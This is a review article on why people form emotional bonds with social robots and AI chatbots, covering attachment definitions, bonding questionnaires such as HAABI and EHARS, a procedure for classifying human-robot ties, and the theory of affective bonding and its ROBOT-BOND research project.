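# Affective bonding with machines: which perceived features of an artificial partner predict emotional ties

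## What a bond with a machine is and how it is measured

People form emotional ties with social robots, companion chatbots such as Replika and general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, often while knowing that they are machines. Psychologists, communication scholars and robotics researchers study these ties under several names, including attachment, companionship, friendship and bonding. In 2025, Elly Konijn, Daniel Preciado Vanegas and Peggy van Minkelen proposed a theory of affective bonding, which explains these ties by how a person perceives an artificial partner (any robot, chatbot or other AI system that someone interacts with socially) and what that partner does for the person. Testing such a theory requires an agreed definition of a bond and a way to tell when someone has one, but the field is short of both.

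Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, quote a user of conversational AI, participant A36, who logged in on a new phone and found that the AI no longer remembered their earlier conversations. Until then it had kept track of A36's preferences and answered in a way that suited A36's personality. A36 spoke of grief and told the interviewers, "It felt like losing a close friend I'd known for years." The app could presumably still chat as fluently as before, but A36 missed the partner with whom they had shared a past.

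### Bond, attachment and the terms around them

Konijn and colleagues define bonding as "feeling emotionally or affectively connected, or social affection toward someone". Khan and Blagrove (2026) quote this definition with approval in *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human–Robot Dyads*. The definition does not require the partner to be human or to feel anything back.

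Attachment means a good deal more, at least in developmental psychology. John Bowlby, the British psychiatrist who founded attachment theory, described a system that works rather like a thermostat. A child keeps track of whether a protective figure is within reach. When danger, illness, fatigue or the figure's absence pushes the child's sense of safety below a set point, the child goes looking for the figure. Mary Ainsworth, who developed the theory with Bowlby, later separated attachment from the wider class of affectional bonds, for which she gave five criteria:

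- persistence: the tie lasts;
- specificity: it is a tie to one figure, and no other figure will do instead;
- emotional significance: the tie matters to the person;
- proximity: the person wants to stay near the figure or in contact;
- separation distress: the person suffers when something forces the two apart.

A sixth criterion, security, distinguishes an attachment from other affectional bonds. The person must seek comfort from the partner when distressed, using them as a "safe haven", and rely on them as a "secure base" from which to explore. Even a close, lasting, exclusive and rewarding relationship is not an attachment by Ainsworth's definition without these two functions.

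A36's story meets some of these criteria. The tie clearly mattered to A36, and the separation was painful. The bond was also specific to one partner, though in an unusual way. The same app under the same login did not replace the partner A36 had lost, which suggests that A36 was bonded to the one with the memories. The published quotations don't show whether A36 turned to the AI when frightened, or took on new things more boldly because of it. A36 therefore probably had an affectional bond, but the quotations are not enough to tell whether it was an attachment.

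Konijn and colleagues avoid the word "attachment" for roughly this reason. In the passage that Khan and Blagrove quote, they want to avoid the connotations of attachment theory and find bonding "more appropriate to describe human-robot relationship formation as a process". A theory of how ties form needs a term that covers weak or half-formed ties, whereas attachment, in Ainsworth's sense, applies only once the partner provides security. Evidence that someone has bonded with a robot in this sense therefore does not show that the robot makes them feel safe.

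A third candidate is the parasocial relationship, the one-sided sense of intimacy that audiences develop with a television presenter or fictional character who does not know they exist. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described it in 1956. Chen and colleagues doubt that it fits a system that answers in real time, adapts to its user and remembers earlier exchanges. The review *Is Interaction Between Human and Artificial Intelligence-Driven Agents (Para)Social?* finds that AI researchers tend to misconstrue the concept by including reciprocity and sociability in it, and recommends keeping it within its original limits. "One-sided" can also refer to either the exchange or the feeling. The exchange with a chatbot runs both ways, but whether the machine has anything corresponding to affection is a separate question, and a person can bond with it without knowing the answer.

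Anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human traits in something non-human, is a way of perceiving rather than a bond. It results in perceived human-likeness, the degree to which a person sees human traits in a particular partner, whatever its actual design. Mind perception is the part of this that concerns mental capacities, either agency (planning and acting) or experience (feeling). People anthropomorphise readily. Khan and Blagrove point to owners of robotic vacuum cleaners who name the machines, give them a gender and rearrange the home around them, and conclude that such language alone cannot prove that a bond has formed. People may also engage socially with a machine without anthropomorphising it. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) cites work by Seibt and colleagues on "sociomorphing", in which users respond directly to a robot's machine-like capacities for social coordination.

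Studies of bonding often refer to mediation, a pattern in which one variable affects another through a third, called the mediator. For example, a robot that seems more human might satisfy more of its owner's need for company, and the owner might grow fonder of it as a result. In the usual linear model, *a* is the effect of the predictor on the mediator, *b* is the effect of the mediator on the outcome at a given level of the predictor, and *c′* is the predictor's remaining direct effect. The total effect is *c = c′ + ab*, and *ab* is the mediated part. Researchers can run the same calculation on answers collected in a single sitting, but those answers don't establish which variable came first. A mediation result from a one-off survey therefore shows that one causal order fits the data, and other orders may fit just as well.

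### Questionnaires for ties with AI

Most of what researchers know about these ties comes from people rating statements about themselves. *Using attachment theory to conceptualize and measure the experiences in human-AI relationships* (Yang and Oshio, 2025) starts from research on adult attachment, which describes people along two dimensions. Attachment anxiety is worry about abandonment and heightened alertness to threats. Attachment avoidance is a habit of avoiding intimacy and keeping others at a distance.

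Before writing a scale, the researchers examined whether AI serves attachment functions at all. In April 2024 they gave 56 Chinese adults with experience of AI a six-item survey that psychologists normally use to find out whom a person turns to. Two items concern proximity (for instance, whom the respondent most likes to spend time with), two concern the safe haven and two the secure base. Respondents who chose AI on either item of a pair counted as using it for that function. By this measure, 52% sought proximity to AI. Because this criterion is lenient and the respondents were recruited through a social networking app, the result shows that some users answer this way but provides little evidence of how common they are.

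A further pilot with 63 people led to the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale, or EHARS. Yang and Oshio then tested its reliability and validity in a larger formal study. *Is your chatbot your friend?*, an article in the magazine Cosmos, reports that the study had 265 participants. Yang and Oshio describe anxiety toward AI as a strong need for emotional reassurance from the AI and a fear of getting inadequate responses. One item reads "I often want the AI to express intimacy and commitment to me". Avoidance is discomfort with closeness, as in "I prefer to keep distance from the AI". Fear of abandonment, which is central to anxiety in human relationships, is largely absent because users seldom expect an AI to leave them.

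Yang and Oshio call it hasty to assume an attachment between people and AI, since an AI system is always available, cannot choose to leave and (in the case of a chatbot) cannot hold anyone. Borrowing dimensions of attachment style creates a further difficulty, because a style describes how someone conducts a relationship and assumes that one exists. Someone who uses ChatGPT for spreadsheets and wants no closeness with it will score as avoidant. So may someone who feels drawn to a companion chatbot and is fighting the feeling, although the two cases are very different for a theory of how bonds arise.

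Chen and colleagues instead developed their items from users' accounts. They interviewed 52 people aged 18 to 35, recruited through Chinese platforms such as Rednote and WeChat, who already had emotional interactions with an AI; 35 described it as a romantic partner and 17 as a friend. Coders identified 477 meaningful passages and grouped them into 48 themes and then six dimensions, which the team turned into statements. After expert review, the team gave the remaining 49 statements to 673 Chinese users of conversational AI. These users had a mean age of 23, and four fifths of them mainly used general-purpose systems.

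Of these, 199 regarded the AI as a tool or assistant. The other 474 regarded it as a confidant, friend, romantic partner or family member, and their answers went into a factor analysis, a technique that groups together items which people tend to answer alike. Half of the 474 served to find the grouping and half to check it. The result is the Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI), with 20 items that respondents rate from 1 to 5. It has four factors of five items each:

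- emotional realism, the sense that the connection is genuine and mutual ("I believe the AI genuinely cares about me");
- separation anxiety ("I would feel heartbroken if the AI could not recognize me", after a system update);
- emotional investment, which covers confiding in the AI and also comforting it ("I often proactively share my daily life with the AI");
- romantic intimacy ("I enjoy having intimate interactions with the AI").

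People answer these items consistently, with a Cronbach's alpha (an index of internal agreement that runs up to 1) of .905 for the whole scale. Total scores rise with anxiety toward AI on the EHARS (a correlation of .54) and fall with avoidance (−.38). They also correlate more strongly with the share of a person's AI use that is emotional (.44) than with daily hours of use (.27), as they should if the scale measures bonding rather than heavy use. The average score is 2.23 among people who see the AI as a tool or assistant, 3.59 among those who see it as a confidant, and 4.17 among those who see it as a friend, partner or relative. These group differences are weaker evidence for the scale than they may appear, because respondents were grouped by what they said the AI was to them, and the scale's items are a more detailed version of much the same question.

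Two features of the HAABI complicate its use as the outcome in a test of Konijn and colleagues' theory. First, the theory treats felt realness as something that helps bring about a bond, but Chen and colleagues expressly decline to treat it as an antecedent and include it in the bond itself. Five of the 20 items measure felt realness, and one of these measures mind perception, since it asks about willingness to believe that the AI has "a sense of independent consciousness". If a study found that felt realness or mind perception predicted the total score, the correlation would partly reflect this overlap between predictor and outcome. Researchers could avoid this by leaving that subscale out of the outcome. Second, Chen and colleagues dropped every reverse-worded statement because those statements clustered together by wording and not by content. This is a common solution to a common problem,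 but it means that a respondent who agrees with every statement gets a high bonding score.

Romance makes up a quarter of the HAABI because the interviewees talked about it, and two thirds of them had an AI partner. Questionnaires that start from other sources have different structures. Banks (2025), in *Measuring Machine Companionship*, started from a definition of companionship as a positive, coordinated connection that unfolds over time and that people pursue for its own sake, and wrote items to fit it. Answers from 467 people who interact with AI companions fell into two factors, "eudaimonic exchange" and "connective coordination", which a second sample of 249 broadly supported. Khan and Blagrove mention two further questionnaires, both called the AI Attachment Scale, that have different factor structures. Factor analysis can only group the statements in a questionnaire, so the number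 of factors depends at least as much on the author's idea of the bond as on the bond itself.

### What reviewers found when they compared the measures

Research on robots has the same problem. *Exploring Emotional Connections*, by Mitchell and Jeon, reviewed 30 empirical studies of emotional ties with robots from 2009 to 2024. All 30 relied on participants' own ratings or descriptions, and nine also used objective measures such as the amount of physical contact, facial expressions or the robot's activity logs. Seventeen took place in laboratories, and 16 lasted a day or less. A one-day study cannot show whether a bond persists, which is the first criterion on Ainsworth's list, so by her definition more than half of these studies could not have found attachment.

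The instruments make a strange collection. Nine studies used established psychological questionnaires, including one for friendship, a love scale from 1970 and subscales for the rapport between customers and employees. Three adapted scales for pet owners, two borrowed a scale for attachment to consumer products, and eight used original or unvalidated questions. Where two measures meet in one study they do not always agree. Mitchell and Jeon describe work by Huang and colleagues in which 16 students built robots over two months, grew fonder of them and disliked having to take them apart, yet scores on an adapted pet-attachment scale showed no significant correlation with the students' affection. (With 16 people only a correlation of about .5 or more would have reached significance, so this is a warning sign and no more.)

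Some studies had participants rate how warm, friendly or cuddly the robot was. Mitchell and Jeon observe that such ratings "do not measure attachment directly but instead assess factors associated with attachment". Khan and Blagrove quote this remark as if it applied to the instruments in general, but the original sentence was only about these ratings. Mitchell and Jeon's review does also criticize current measures more broadly, for often leaving out whether people treat the robot as a safe haven or secure base, and whether they seek it out or miss it.

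In *Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Measurement of Machine Companionship*, Banks and Li (2025) searched more broadly, for work on companionship with machines of all kinds. They found 5,708 records and kept 71 after screening, 45 of them empirical. Participants in the empirical studies had to have interacted with the machine at least three times, or the data had to account for repeated use, a requirement that most of the field does not meet. Even so, the 71 works contained more than 50 distinct measured variables. With so many outcomes in use, two papers can both report that human-likeness "increases bonding" without measuring any of the same variables.

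Banks and Li also disagree with the theory of affective bonding. They treat satisfied needs as an outcome of companionship that researchers should keep separate from companionship itself, whereas Konijn and colleagues hold that need fulfilment comes first and the bond follows. Both could be true over time, with each leading to the other. But if a questionnaire mixes the two, for example by counting "it supports me when I need it" as a sign of the bond, it can't help researchers determine which influences which.

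### A procedure for classifying ties

Khan and Blagrove's answer to the disorder is to stop inferring bonds from ratings and to demand specific evidence. They put four questions to any pair of a person and a machine:

1. Is there a tie to classify? The person must show persistence beyond the first few weeks of novelty, must seek contact voluntarily, must show distress at an actual interruption and must report that the relationship matters.
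2. Is the tie selective? The person must prefer this agent to a matched alternative, ideally an identical unit that differs only in its history with the person, and must show the preference in behaviour.
3. What does the agent regulate? Some bodily or affective state must change with the agent present. A smaller rise in the stress hormone cortisol during a difficult task would be an example.
4. Do the security functions operate? Under stress or uncertainty the person must seek this agent out, or must explore more when it is available than when it is not.

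Every question except the one about regulation can be answered "met", "not met" or "not tested". "Not tested" is important because it separates a robot that never faced a test of security from a robot that failed one, and the two look the same in the usual reporting. The answers combine into six verdicts.

| Verdict | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Attachment | A tie, selectivity and the security functions |
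| Affective social bond | A tie, selectivity and regulation |
| Affiliative preference | A tie and selectivity; regulation not tested |
| Affectional tie | A tie; selectivity and regulation not tested |
| Non-specific regulation | A bodily change in the agent's presence, with no sign that it depends on this agent |
| No relationship to classify | No sufficient marks of a tie, usually because the encounter was too short |

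A home study by Nozawa and colleagues, discussed by Khan and Blagrove, shows how the procedure applies to a strong piece of research. The researchers placed a robot with families for seven days, staged a separation and reunion for each child, and recorded cardiac measures and how long the child touched the robot. Children increased their physical contact with the robot during the separation. The title refers to bonding and a safe haven, and the abstract to an attachment bond, but the evidence is weaker when each question is considered separately. Seven days is too short for the novelty to wear off. No child could choose between the robot and an identical one, so the study did not test selectivity. The cardiac measures are relevant to regulation. On security, the children sought the robot under stress, as they would a safe haven. But Khan and Blagrove allow a positive answer on security only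 where a study has established selectivity, because a safe haven is by definition one particular figure. The study also compared children with a robot to children without one, rather than varying the robot's availability for the same child. The result therefore counts as non-specific regulation, since a soft toy of the right kind might have worked as well and the design could not have shown this.

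Khan and Blagrove find that only one of the studies they classify explicitly establishes selectivity and that none combines it with regulation. By their standard, nobody has yet demonstrated an affective social bond between a human and a robot.

Khan and Blagrove do not apply their rules consistently. The rules require all four marks of a tie before any relationship counts, yet Khan and Blagrove find an affectional tie in the study of vacuum-cleaner owners, while noting that no interruption occurred and so distress at separation was not observed. They find "no relationship to classify" in a five-month study of a robot in a toddler classroom, which did record persistence, because the researchers did not assess distress or emotional significance. Khan and Blagrove say that, for simplicity, they did not enforce their full design standards on published work. That is understandable, but it makes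 the individual classifications less firm than the table suggests.

The other is the demand for bodily regulation. Khan and Blagrove justify it on the grounds that preference and reported affection are easy to manufacture. A system that stores a user's history and greets the user by name will produce both, and a company can copy the whole persona to another machine. They argue that a physiological change that depends on one specific agent cannot be faked this way. This makes sense for a robot with a body, but with a chatbot it is hard to say what the specific agent is, apart from the persona and the history. In their ideal test of selectivity, a person should still prefer the original after its history has moved to a duplicate, but with software the person may be unable to tell the two apart. A36 would very likely have welcomed the old memories back on any server. Khan and Blagrove also use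 almost the same name for something more demanding than the felt connection that Konijn and colleagues call a bond. If a bond is a felt connection, then asking people what they feel gives direct evidence of it, though self-report is always imperfect.

### Degrees of attachment or different kinds of tie

In 2022, Rabb and colleagues proposed placing all ties between humans and robots on a spectrum from weak to strong attachment, according to how many attachment behaviours a person shows and how marked they are. Mitchell and Jeon describe Ainsworth's strict definition correctly but adopt the spectrum instead, for practical reasons. Most relationships with robots are slight, and a definition limited to the deepest ties would exclude nearly everything researchers can observe, including weak ties that affect whether people enjoy a robot and keep using it. A therapeutic robot may also need a strong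 attachment to do its job, while a household robot may need a weak one. Finally, a graded measure can track a relationship as it grows or fades, which a yes-or-no classification cannot do.

Khan and Blagrove accept that weak ties matter but reject placing all ties on a single scale of strength. Such a scale assumes that the components of a tie rise and fall together. Khan and Blagrove cite research on humans and animals in which the components vary separately. Adults, for example, tend to get security from a few figures but spread intimacy and disclosure over many. If one person strongly prefers a particular robot but isn't calmed by it, and another is calmed by any robot of that model, they have different kinds of bond, and neither is stronger. They argue that when a concept proves too narrow, researchers should add other concepts beside it rather than stretch it to cover everything.

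The HAABI data bear on this dispute, although Chen and colleagues did not collect them for that purpose. If the tie were a single quantity, a one-factor model should fit the answers well, but it fits poorly. Its comparative fit index is .827, compared with .919 for the four-factor model, and researchers conventionally look for more than .90. Yet the four factors correlate with one another at between .57 and .81, so people who report one component of the bond mostly report the others too. Adding a general bonding factor to the specific ones improves the fit slightly, though a criterion that penalises complexity favours the four-factor model. The overlap between components gives the spectrum view some support, with a large reservation. The answers come from one questionnaire, completed at one sitting by people who had already described the AI as a confidant or something closer, and general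 enthusiasm can push all such answers in the same direction. Khan and Blagrove's claim also concerns what people do, and what happens in their bodies, when someone offers them a substitute or puts them under stress, which a questionnaire cannot measure.

The two approaches also serve different purposes. A sound questionnaire suits research on whether perceived human-likeness or need fulfilment predicts how connected people feel, because that research needs an outcome that comes in degrees. But calling a high score attachment is a problem, because a user can score 5 on every HAABI item without anyone having checked whether a different chatbot, with the same manner and a copy of the chat history, would satisfy them just as well.

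## What the theory of affective bonding claims

If a bond is a felt connection that comes in degrees, a theory of bonding should explain what strengthens or weakens it. Konijn, Preciado Vanegas and van Minkelen attempt this in *Theory of affective bonding* (2025), a review article in Communication Theory that aims to explain how, when and why people would bond with social robots and other non-human partners. The article integrates earlier research from several fields, so direct tests of the whole framework have to come from other studies.

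The article starts from the observation that people have been fascinated by fictional characters for thousands of years and readily grow fond of beings that are not human. Unlike a character in a novel, a robot can respond, offer help and satisfy some of a person's need to connect, and robots are getting better at all of this.

The abstract mentions "four key propositions" without listing them. CORDIS's *How robots can offer personal support*, the entry in the European Commission's research database for a project on the same model, lists the model's components as emotional states, needs, affordances (the actions that a person perceives the partner as making possible) and how people process information from reality and from media. In field studies of a comforting robot, van Minkelen and Konijn also varied how humanlike it was. These descriptions yield four claims about what creates a bond,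 though the claims may not match the article's propositions one for one.

### Four proposed causes

Someone who sees human traits in a robot should feel more connected to it, other things being equal. The proposed cause is what the person perceives, so giving a robot eyebrows would have no effect if its owner didn't notice them. To count against this claim, an experiment would have to make one group see the robot as more human than another group does, confirm that difference, and then find that both groups bonded equally. The claim doesn't commit Konijn to building robots that imitate people. In the grant description, she calls it a paradox that she wants to create a human feel of connectedness without emulating humans in robots.

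Need fulfilment makes the bond depend on the person's circumstances. A robot that offers company should matter more to someone who lacks company than to someone who has plenty. Konijn reasons this way about extreme cases in *Healthcare, education and AI*, a February 2025 interview from Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. When someone marries a robot or a fictional character, she wonders whether the person is extremely lonely, or perhaps working a hundred-hour week. Evidence that people bond just as strongly with robots that meet none of their needs would count against the claim. So would evidence that people come to feel a robot meets their needs only after they have bonded with it, as one might expect if Banks and Li are right to treat satisfied needs as an outcome of companionship.

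Emotion-driven realism is the most distinctive of the four claims. "Rationally, you know a robot is not a real person", Konijn says in the interview, but if it shows emotions and responds to you, it feels real. Chen and colleagues' summary differs slightly in saying that a person's own affective responses make the encounter feel real, even when the person recognises that the partner is not human. The difference matters when designing a test, because a robot that displays emotion is also more human-like. If people then find it more real, the cause could be its human-likeness or their own feelings. A cleaner experiment would keep the robot the same and change the user's emotional state by other means. If people who felt more did not find the robot more real, that would count against the claim. Evidence that people feel something because the robot already seems real to them would also count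 against it.

The remaining claim concerns affordances. People should feel more affection for a robot that helps them do what they want to do than for an equally charming robot that doesn't. Finding that people bonded as strongly with the unhelpful robot would count against this claim. The claim would also fail if helpfulness made people use the robot more without making them fonder of it, just as many people rely on a dishwasher but feel no affection for it.

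Neither the abstract nor the project description specifies how much each cause contributes, or whether a bond can form if one of them is missing. This makes the theory hard to refute by testing one cause at a time. If a study finds that human-likeness makes no difference, a defender can reply that people bonded with that robot because it was useful. If usefulness makes no difference, the defender can reply that the robot met a need for company. A demanding test would measure all four causes at once, with predictions made beforehand about which should matter for which people.

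### From film characters to machines

Konijn studied acting before she studied robots. She enrolled in drama school at eighteen and asked her teachers why some of her performances worked and others did not. They answered, "You feel it when it's real." She turned to psychology to find out more, and according to her profile at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, her doctoral research became the basis of a documentary on how professional actors deal with emotions.

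A related puzzle is why audiences weep for characters they know are invented. Explanations based on empathy or identification work well for likeable heroes, but viewers also enjoy cruel or repulsive characters. In 2003 Johan Hoorn and Konijn proposed a model to cover both kinds of character, called Perceiving and Experiencing Fictional Characters (PEFiC). Its central idea is that a character can attract and repel the same viewer at the same time. They called the tendency to approach "involvement" and the tendency to keep away "distance". When Konijn and Hoorn tested the model in 2005 with protagonists from feature films, involvement and distance together explained viewers' appreciation of a character better than either did alone.

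In the mid-2000s, Henriette van Vugt, working with Hoorn and Konijn, extended the model to interactive characters. Unlike a film character, an animated assistant on a computer screen can explain a program to the user or get in the way of using it. The extended model, I-PEFiC, therefore adds the user's judgement of what the character lets them do and their intention to use it.

The name "theory of affective bonding" is also older than the 2025 article, which is the latest in a long line of work. In 2020, Hoorn used it for ideas from media psychology about engagement with virtual characters, in the second part of a theory of robot communication. It appears again in *Communicating with and Relating to Social Robots*, Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's description of a project that ran from 2020 to 2025 and combined the theory with a linguistic theory to program robots.

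### I-PEFiC step by step

Suppose a physiotherapist lends a small humanoid robot to Wim, a 71-year-old widower who has just come home after a hip replacement. Twice a day the robot leads him through his exercises, counts the repetitions and asks how his hip feels. I-PEFiC divides his first meeting with it into three phases: encoding, comparison and response.

During encoding, Wim judges what he sees on four dimensions:

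- affordances: the counting helps him, but the robot stops whenever he leaves the camera's view, which is an obstacle;
- ethics: it has a patient manner, but it also films him in his pyjamas;
- aesthetics: he likes the round face and dislikes the exposed cables;
- realism: the voice could be a person's, the hands could not.

In the model, the favourable and unfavourable sides of a dimension are separate judgements, so Wim doesn't have to reach a single verdict on each dimension. Paauwe, Hoorn and colleagues (2015) define a robot's perceived form realism this way, as the result of weighing the features that seem realistic against those that seem unrealistic.

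In the comparison phase, Wim relates these judgements to himself and his goals. He considers how similar the robot is to him, whether a feature matters for anything he wants (its relevance) and whether he expects good or bad results from it (its valence). Wim wants to walk to the Saturday market by spring, so the counting is relevant and has positive valence. The camera is also relevant, because he values his privacy, but its valence is negative. The cables affect nothing he cares about and soon stop mattering. This phase explains why the same design can affect people differently, and why a prettier robot may do little for someone with an urgent practical goal.

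The response phase produces involvement and distance at the same time. Suppose a researcher asks Wim to rate each from 0 to 10, and he gives 7 for involvement and 6 for distance. His neighbour Els, who has no use for the robot, gives 1 and 0. If the researcher subtracted distance from involvement, both would score 1, although Wim has strong mixed feelings and Els is indifferent. A single scale from dislike to like could hide the same difference.

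In I-PEFiC, the person next forms intentions to use the robot. These depend on affordances as well as on involvement and distance, so a person may plan to keep using a machine they don't much care for. Wim decides to keep the robot for now, although he has no bond with it yet.

### From first meeting to bond

In the third week Wim sleeps badly, starts his exercises in low spirits and gives up halfway. The robot asks whether he is in pain and proposes a shorter set, which he finds comforting. According to the claim about emotion-driven realism, this comfort makes the robot seem more real to him, although he knows it runs a program. Meanwhile his hip improves. The robot supports the task he has set himself, helps him feel competent again and breaks the morning silence, so according to the theory it also meets his needs. By the sixth week he says he has grown fond of it, and he is sorry when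 the physiotherapist talks of taking it back. Wim now has an affective bond as Konijn and colleagues define it.

Els, who has healthy hips and daily visits from her grandchildren, could spend the same six weeks with the same robot and feel nothing of the kind. Konijn promises in her grant description to explain how and why people differ in relating to robots, and I-PEFiC's comparison with personal goals gives her a way to do so.

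Familiarity alone might explain Wim's fondness, since he has spent a lot of time with the robot. Research on infants gives some reason to doubt this. Khan and Blagrove cite an early longitudinal study in which the figure a baby selected was not reliably the one who did most of the routine care, so bonding does not always follow exposure, at least in humans. Wim may also be delighted to be walking again, and his delight may spill over onto whatever was in the room. This is harder to rule out. A researcher would need to compare Wim with patients who recovered equally well in the company of a robot that played no part in their exercises. If those patients grew just as fond of their robots, spillover would explain the result better than task-aligned affordances do.

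### Computers as social actors

An older account, put forward in the 1990s by Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues, requires far less of the machine. They argued that computers are social actors, meaning that people unthinkingly apply the rules of human social life to a computer that gives social cues such as speech. In one well-known experiment, participants worked with a tutoring computer and then evaluated it. They gave kinder evaluations when they answered on that computer than on a different one, much as people go easier on someone to their face.

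On this account, people can treat a machine socially without being lonely, moved by it or well served by it. Konijn describes something similar in the classroom. Children tell her team that they have to pay attention because the robot is looking at them, and she says that a tablet does not create that pressure. Yet a child can pay attention to a robot without being fond of it. Chen and colleagues also distinguish a social response from a bond. They accept that the account helps explain why people respond socially to AI they know is not human, but say it does not fully explain why some interactions become intimate over time.

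The two theories also predict different patterns in the data. If cues trigger social rules automatically, most people should respond within minutes and in much the same way, whatever they want from the machine. If Konijn and colleagues are right, bonds should vary with people's needs and goals. Wim and Els might both thank the robot, but only Wim would miss it. The theories are compatible, since automatic politeness could come first and a bond could grow later in only some people.

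Even the politeness may not last, since Evelien Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2023 and found that participants no longer treated a desktop computer as if it were human. She suggested that the effect may hold only for emerging technology. *How human are our machines?* (2025), a University of Amsterdam dissertation on social robots, also questions how far the framework still applies, given how much machines have advanced since it was conceived. In 2020, Gambino and colleagues, whom Chen and colleagues cite, expected instead that AI agents that communicate in richer and more human-like ways might call up deeper social processing than earlier technology did. Both views could be right if people respond to cues they are not yet used to. That would also be a problem for the theory of affective bonding, because most participants in robot studies have never lived with a robot.

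### Does the theory explain how a bond unfolds?

In the AI Relationship Process framework, published in 2026, a companion chatbot's features shape how the user perceives it, these perceptions shape how the user communicates with it, and this communication gives rise to a relationship. The framework's developers welcome the theory of affective bonding as progress, but object that it identifies what leads to bonding without specifying how the process unfolds.

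Wim's case supports much of the objection. I-PEFiC has ordered steps, but they all fit inside a single encounter. Getting him from there to the sixth week took an invented bad night and a well-timed question, and none of the four claims requires this to happen in the third week, or comfort to come before the improvement in his hip. The claims also don't specify whether a need that the robot meets on Monday changes how human it seems on Tuesday, how many good mornings make up for a bad one, or what is left once the novelty has worn off. Konijn and colleagues promise to explain how people bond, as well as when and why. But they also say that the framework may guide future research on relationship formation over time, which suggests that they think the time course still needs to be worked out.

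The objection applies less to the research that led up to the theory. In its description of the project that ran from 2020 to 2025, Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam says that a person who bonds with a robot communicates with it better, which in turn strengthens the bond. This describes a process that feeds back on itself, so a small early advantage could grow with each conversation. Hoorn's 2020 paper is also about befriending a robot over time, and describes a reflective and an affective loop that run in parallel. He hoped the theory would help developers build robots that detect what stage of emotional engagement a user has reached, which assumes that engagement develops in stages.

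The chain puts causes in order but does not describe change over time. As outlined, it runs once, from the chatbot's features to the relationship, but in a lasting relationship the effects should also run backwards. Someone who has come to regard a chatbot as a friend will probably read its next message more charitably and tell it more, and both responses belong to earlier links in the chain.

The process framework does add communication as a separate step. Suppose two people perceive the same chatbot in the same way, but one tells it about his divorce and the other asks it for recipes. Under the process framework, their relationships with it should diverge because they communicate differently. Under the theory of affective bonding, the difference matters only to the extent that it changes what they feel or which of their needs the chatbot meets. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning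 some users to confide in a chatbot and others to discuss neutral subjects with it, and measuring emotion and need fulfilment along the way. If confiding strengthened the bond only in users who felt more or had more of their needs met, communication would appear to work through the causes that Konijn and colleagues propose. If it also strengthened the bond in other users, the theory would be missing a cause.

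The chain also fits chatbots better than robots. Nearly everything a chatbot does for a person happens through conversation, whereas Wim's robot demonstrates exercises and says little. The chain would apply to him only if moving in time with a machine counted as communication.

### ROBOT-BOND

Konijn is now testing the theory in ROBOT-BOND, a project she leads at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam with an Advanced Grant from the European Research Council. It runs from January 2025 to December 2029. The university's 2025 job advertisement, *PhD Position in Human-Robot-Bonding*, gives the overarching aim as developing and empirically validating a theory of bonding for longer-term interactions. This long-term focus is important because the theory is weakest on the time course of bonding.

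The grant description divides the empirical research into laboratory studies, two work packages in education, one in healthcare and one in therapy. An earlier advertisement, Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam's *2 PhD Positions in Human-Robot-Bonding*, describes the work of two doctoral researchers. One is to test the theory's underlying assumptions in experiments with university students, using psychophysiological measures; the advertisement mentions experience with hormone measurements and EEG (recordings of the brain's electrical activity). The other is to study a robot that tutors primary school children in their times tables. The researchers also plan to work with pupils in special-needs education, disabled young adults and adolescents with mood problems. They planned to buy 40 social robots, including NAO, a small humanoid that schools and laboratories have used for years.

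Each part of the project begins by exploring which robots, communication cues, needs and goals best fit its users. This helps in building a useful robot but could weaken the test of the theory. The claims about needs and affordances both depend on comparing good and bad matches between users and robots, and there will be few bad matches if every group gets the robot that suits it best. The team also plans to develop short new questionnaires for the theory's constructs and validate them on representative samples. Given the state of the existing measures, this may prove as valuable as the experiments.

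The advertisements describe some form of bond as essential for using a social robot effectively over a longer time. This is also an assumption, and researchers could test it in the schools. The children who worked harder because the robot was looking at them might learn their tables well from a machine they feel nothing for. If so, bonding would matter less for education than the project team assumes, though it could still matter for support in therapy.

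CORDIS and the advertisements mention comparisons between types of robot, robots in different roles and studies that follow people over time. They do not mention the comparison Khan and Blagrove ask for, in which people choose between the robot they know and an identical one without the shared history. This comparison would be useful even to researchers who reject their strict terminology. Need fulfilment and task-aligned affordances could in principle make someone fond of any robot that does the job, and a theory of relationships should explain when someone becomes fond of one robot in particular.

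Results are scarce so far. In March 2026 the project's results page, CORDIS's *Understanding Human-Robot Bonding to Optimize Personal Support*, listed one publication, the theory article itself. The closest to an early test is van Minkelen and Konijn's preregistered field studies, based on a "new Human-Robot Bonding framework". Participants completed a stressful task and then interacted with an autonomous humanoid robot that tried to comfort them. The researchers tested all four combinations of high or low designed humanness and high or low designed affordances, and measured bonding, heart rate and perceived stress. Bonding did not differ between the versions of the robot, but participants' receptivity to touch predicted how much they bonded and how relevant they found the interaction.

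This result would count against two of the four claims only if participants noticed the difference in design, because the theory concerns humanness and affordances as people perceive them. To test those claims, Konijn and van Minkelen would need to show how people's perceptions of the robot related to bonding, regardless of which version they met. The result is more discouraging for designers, since design is the part they control. The finding about touch fits the general idea that bonding depends on what a person brings to the encounter, though receptivity to touch is a trait rather than a need that the robot fulfils.

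Perceived stress fell after the interaction in every condition, but heart rate did not, so by Khan and Blagrove's standard the study offers no sign of bodily regulation. Van Minkelen and Konijn suggest that the robot helped people see their situation in more social and affective terms. However, the fall in perceived stress is hard to attribute to the robot, since all four conditions included one and people tend to feel better soon after a stressful task anyway.

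## Perceived human-likeness

Researchers often use "anthropomorphism" to mean a robot's human-like design, how human it seems to someone, or the belief that it has a mind, but these can vary separately. One person may find an exercise robot lifelike without believing that it cares when he gives up halfway, while another may see the same robot as a gadget.

Rüth, Eifler and Schneider (2026), in *Why should I use social chatbots?*, asked 180 people to read an example conversation with a chatbot and rate how human-like it seemed. The ratings were almost unrelated to whether people intended to use such a chatbot (a correlation of .07). The same people then judged five more chatbots, with and without a human-like name and a cartoon avatar, and were slightly keener to use the human-like versions. The results for perception and design can both be true because the correlation compared different people,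 while the experiment compared each person's answers about different chatbots. Someone who finds chatbots very human may still have no wish to talk to one. Intending to use a chatbot is also very different from being fond of it.

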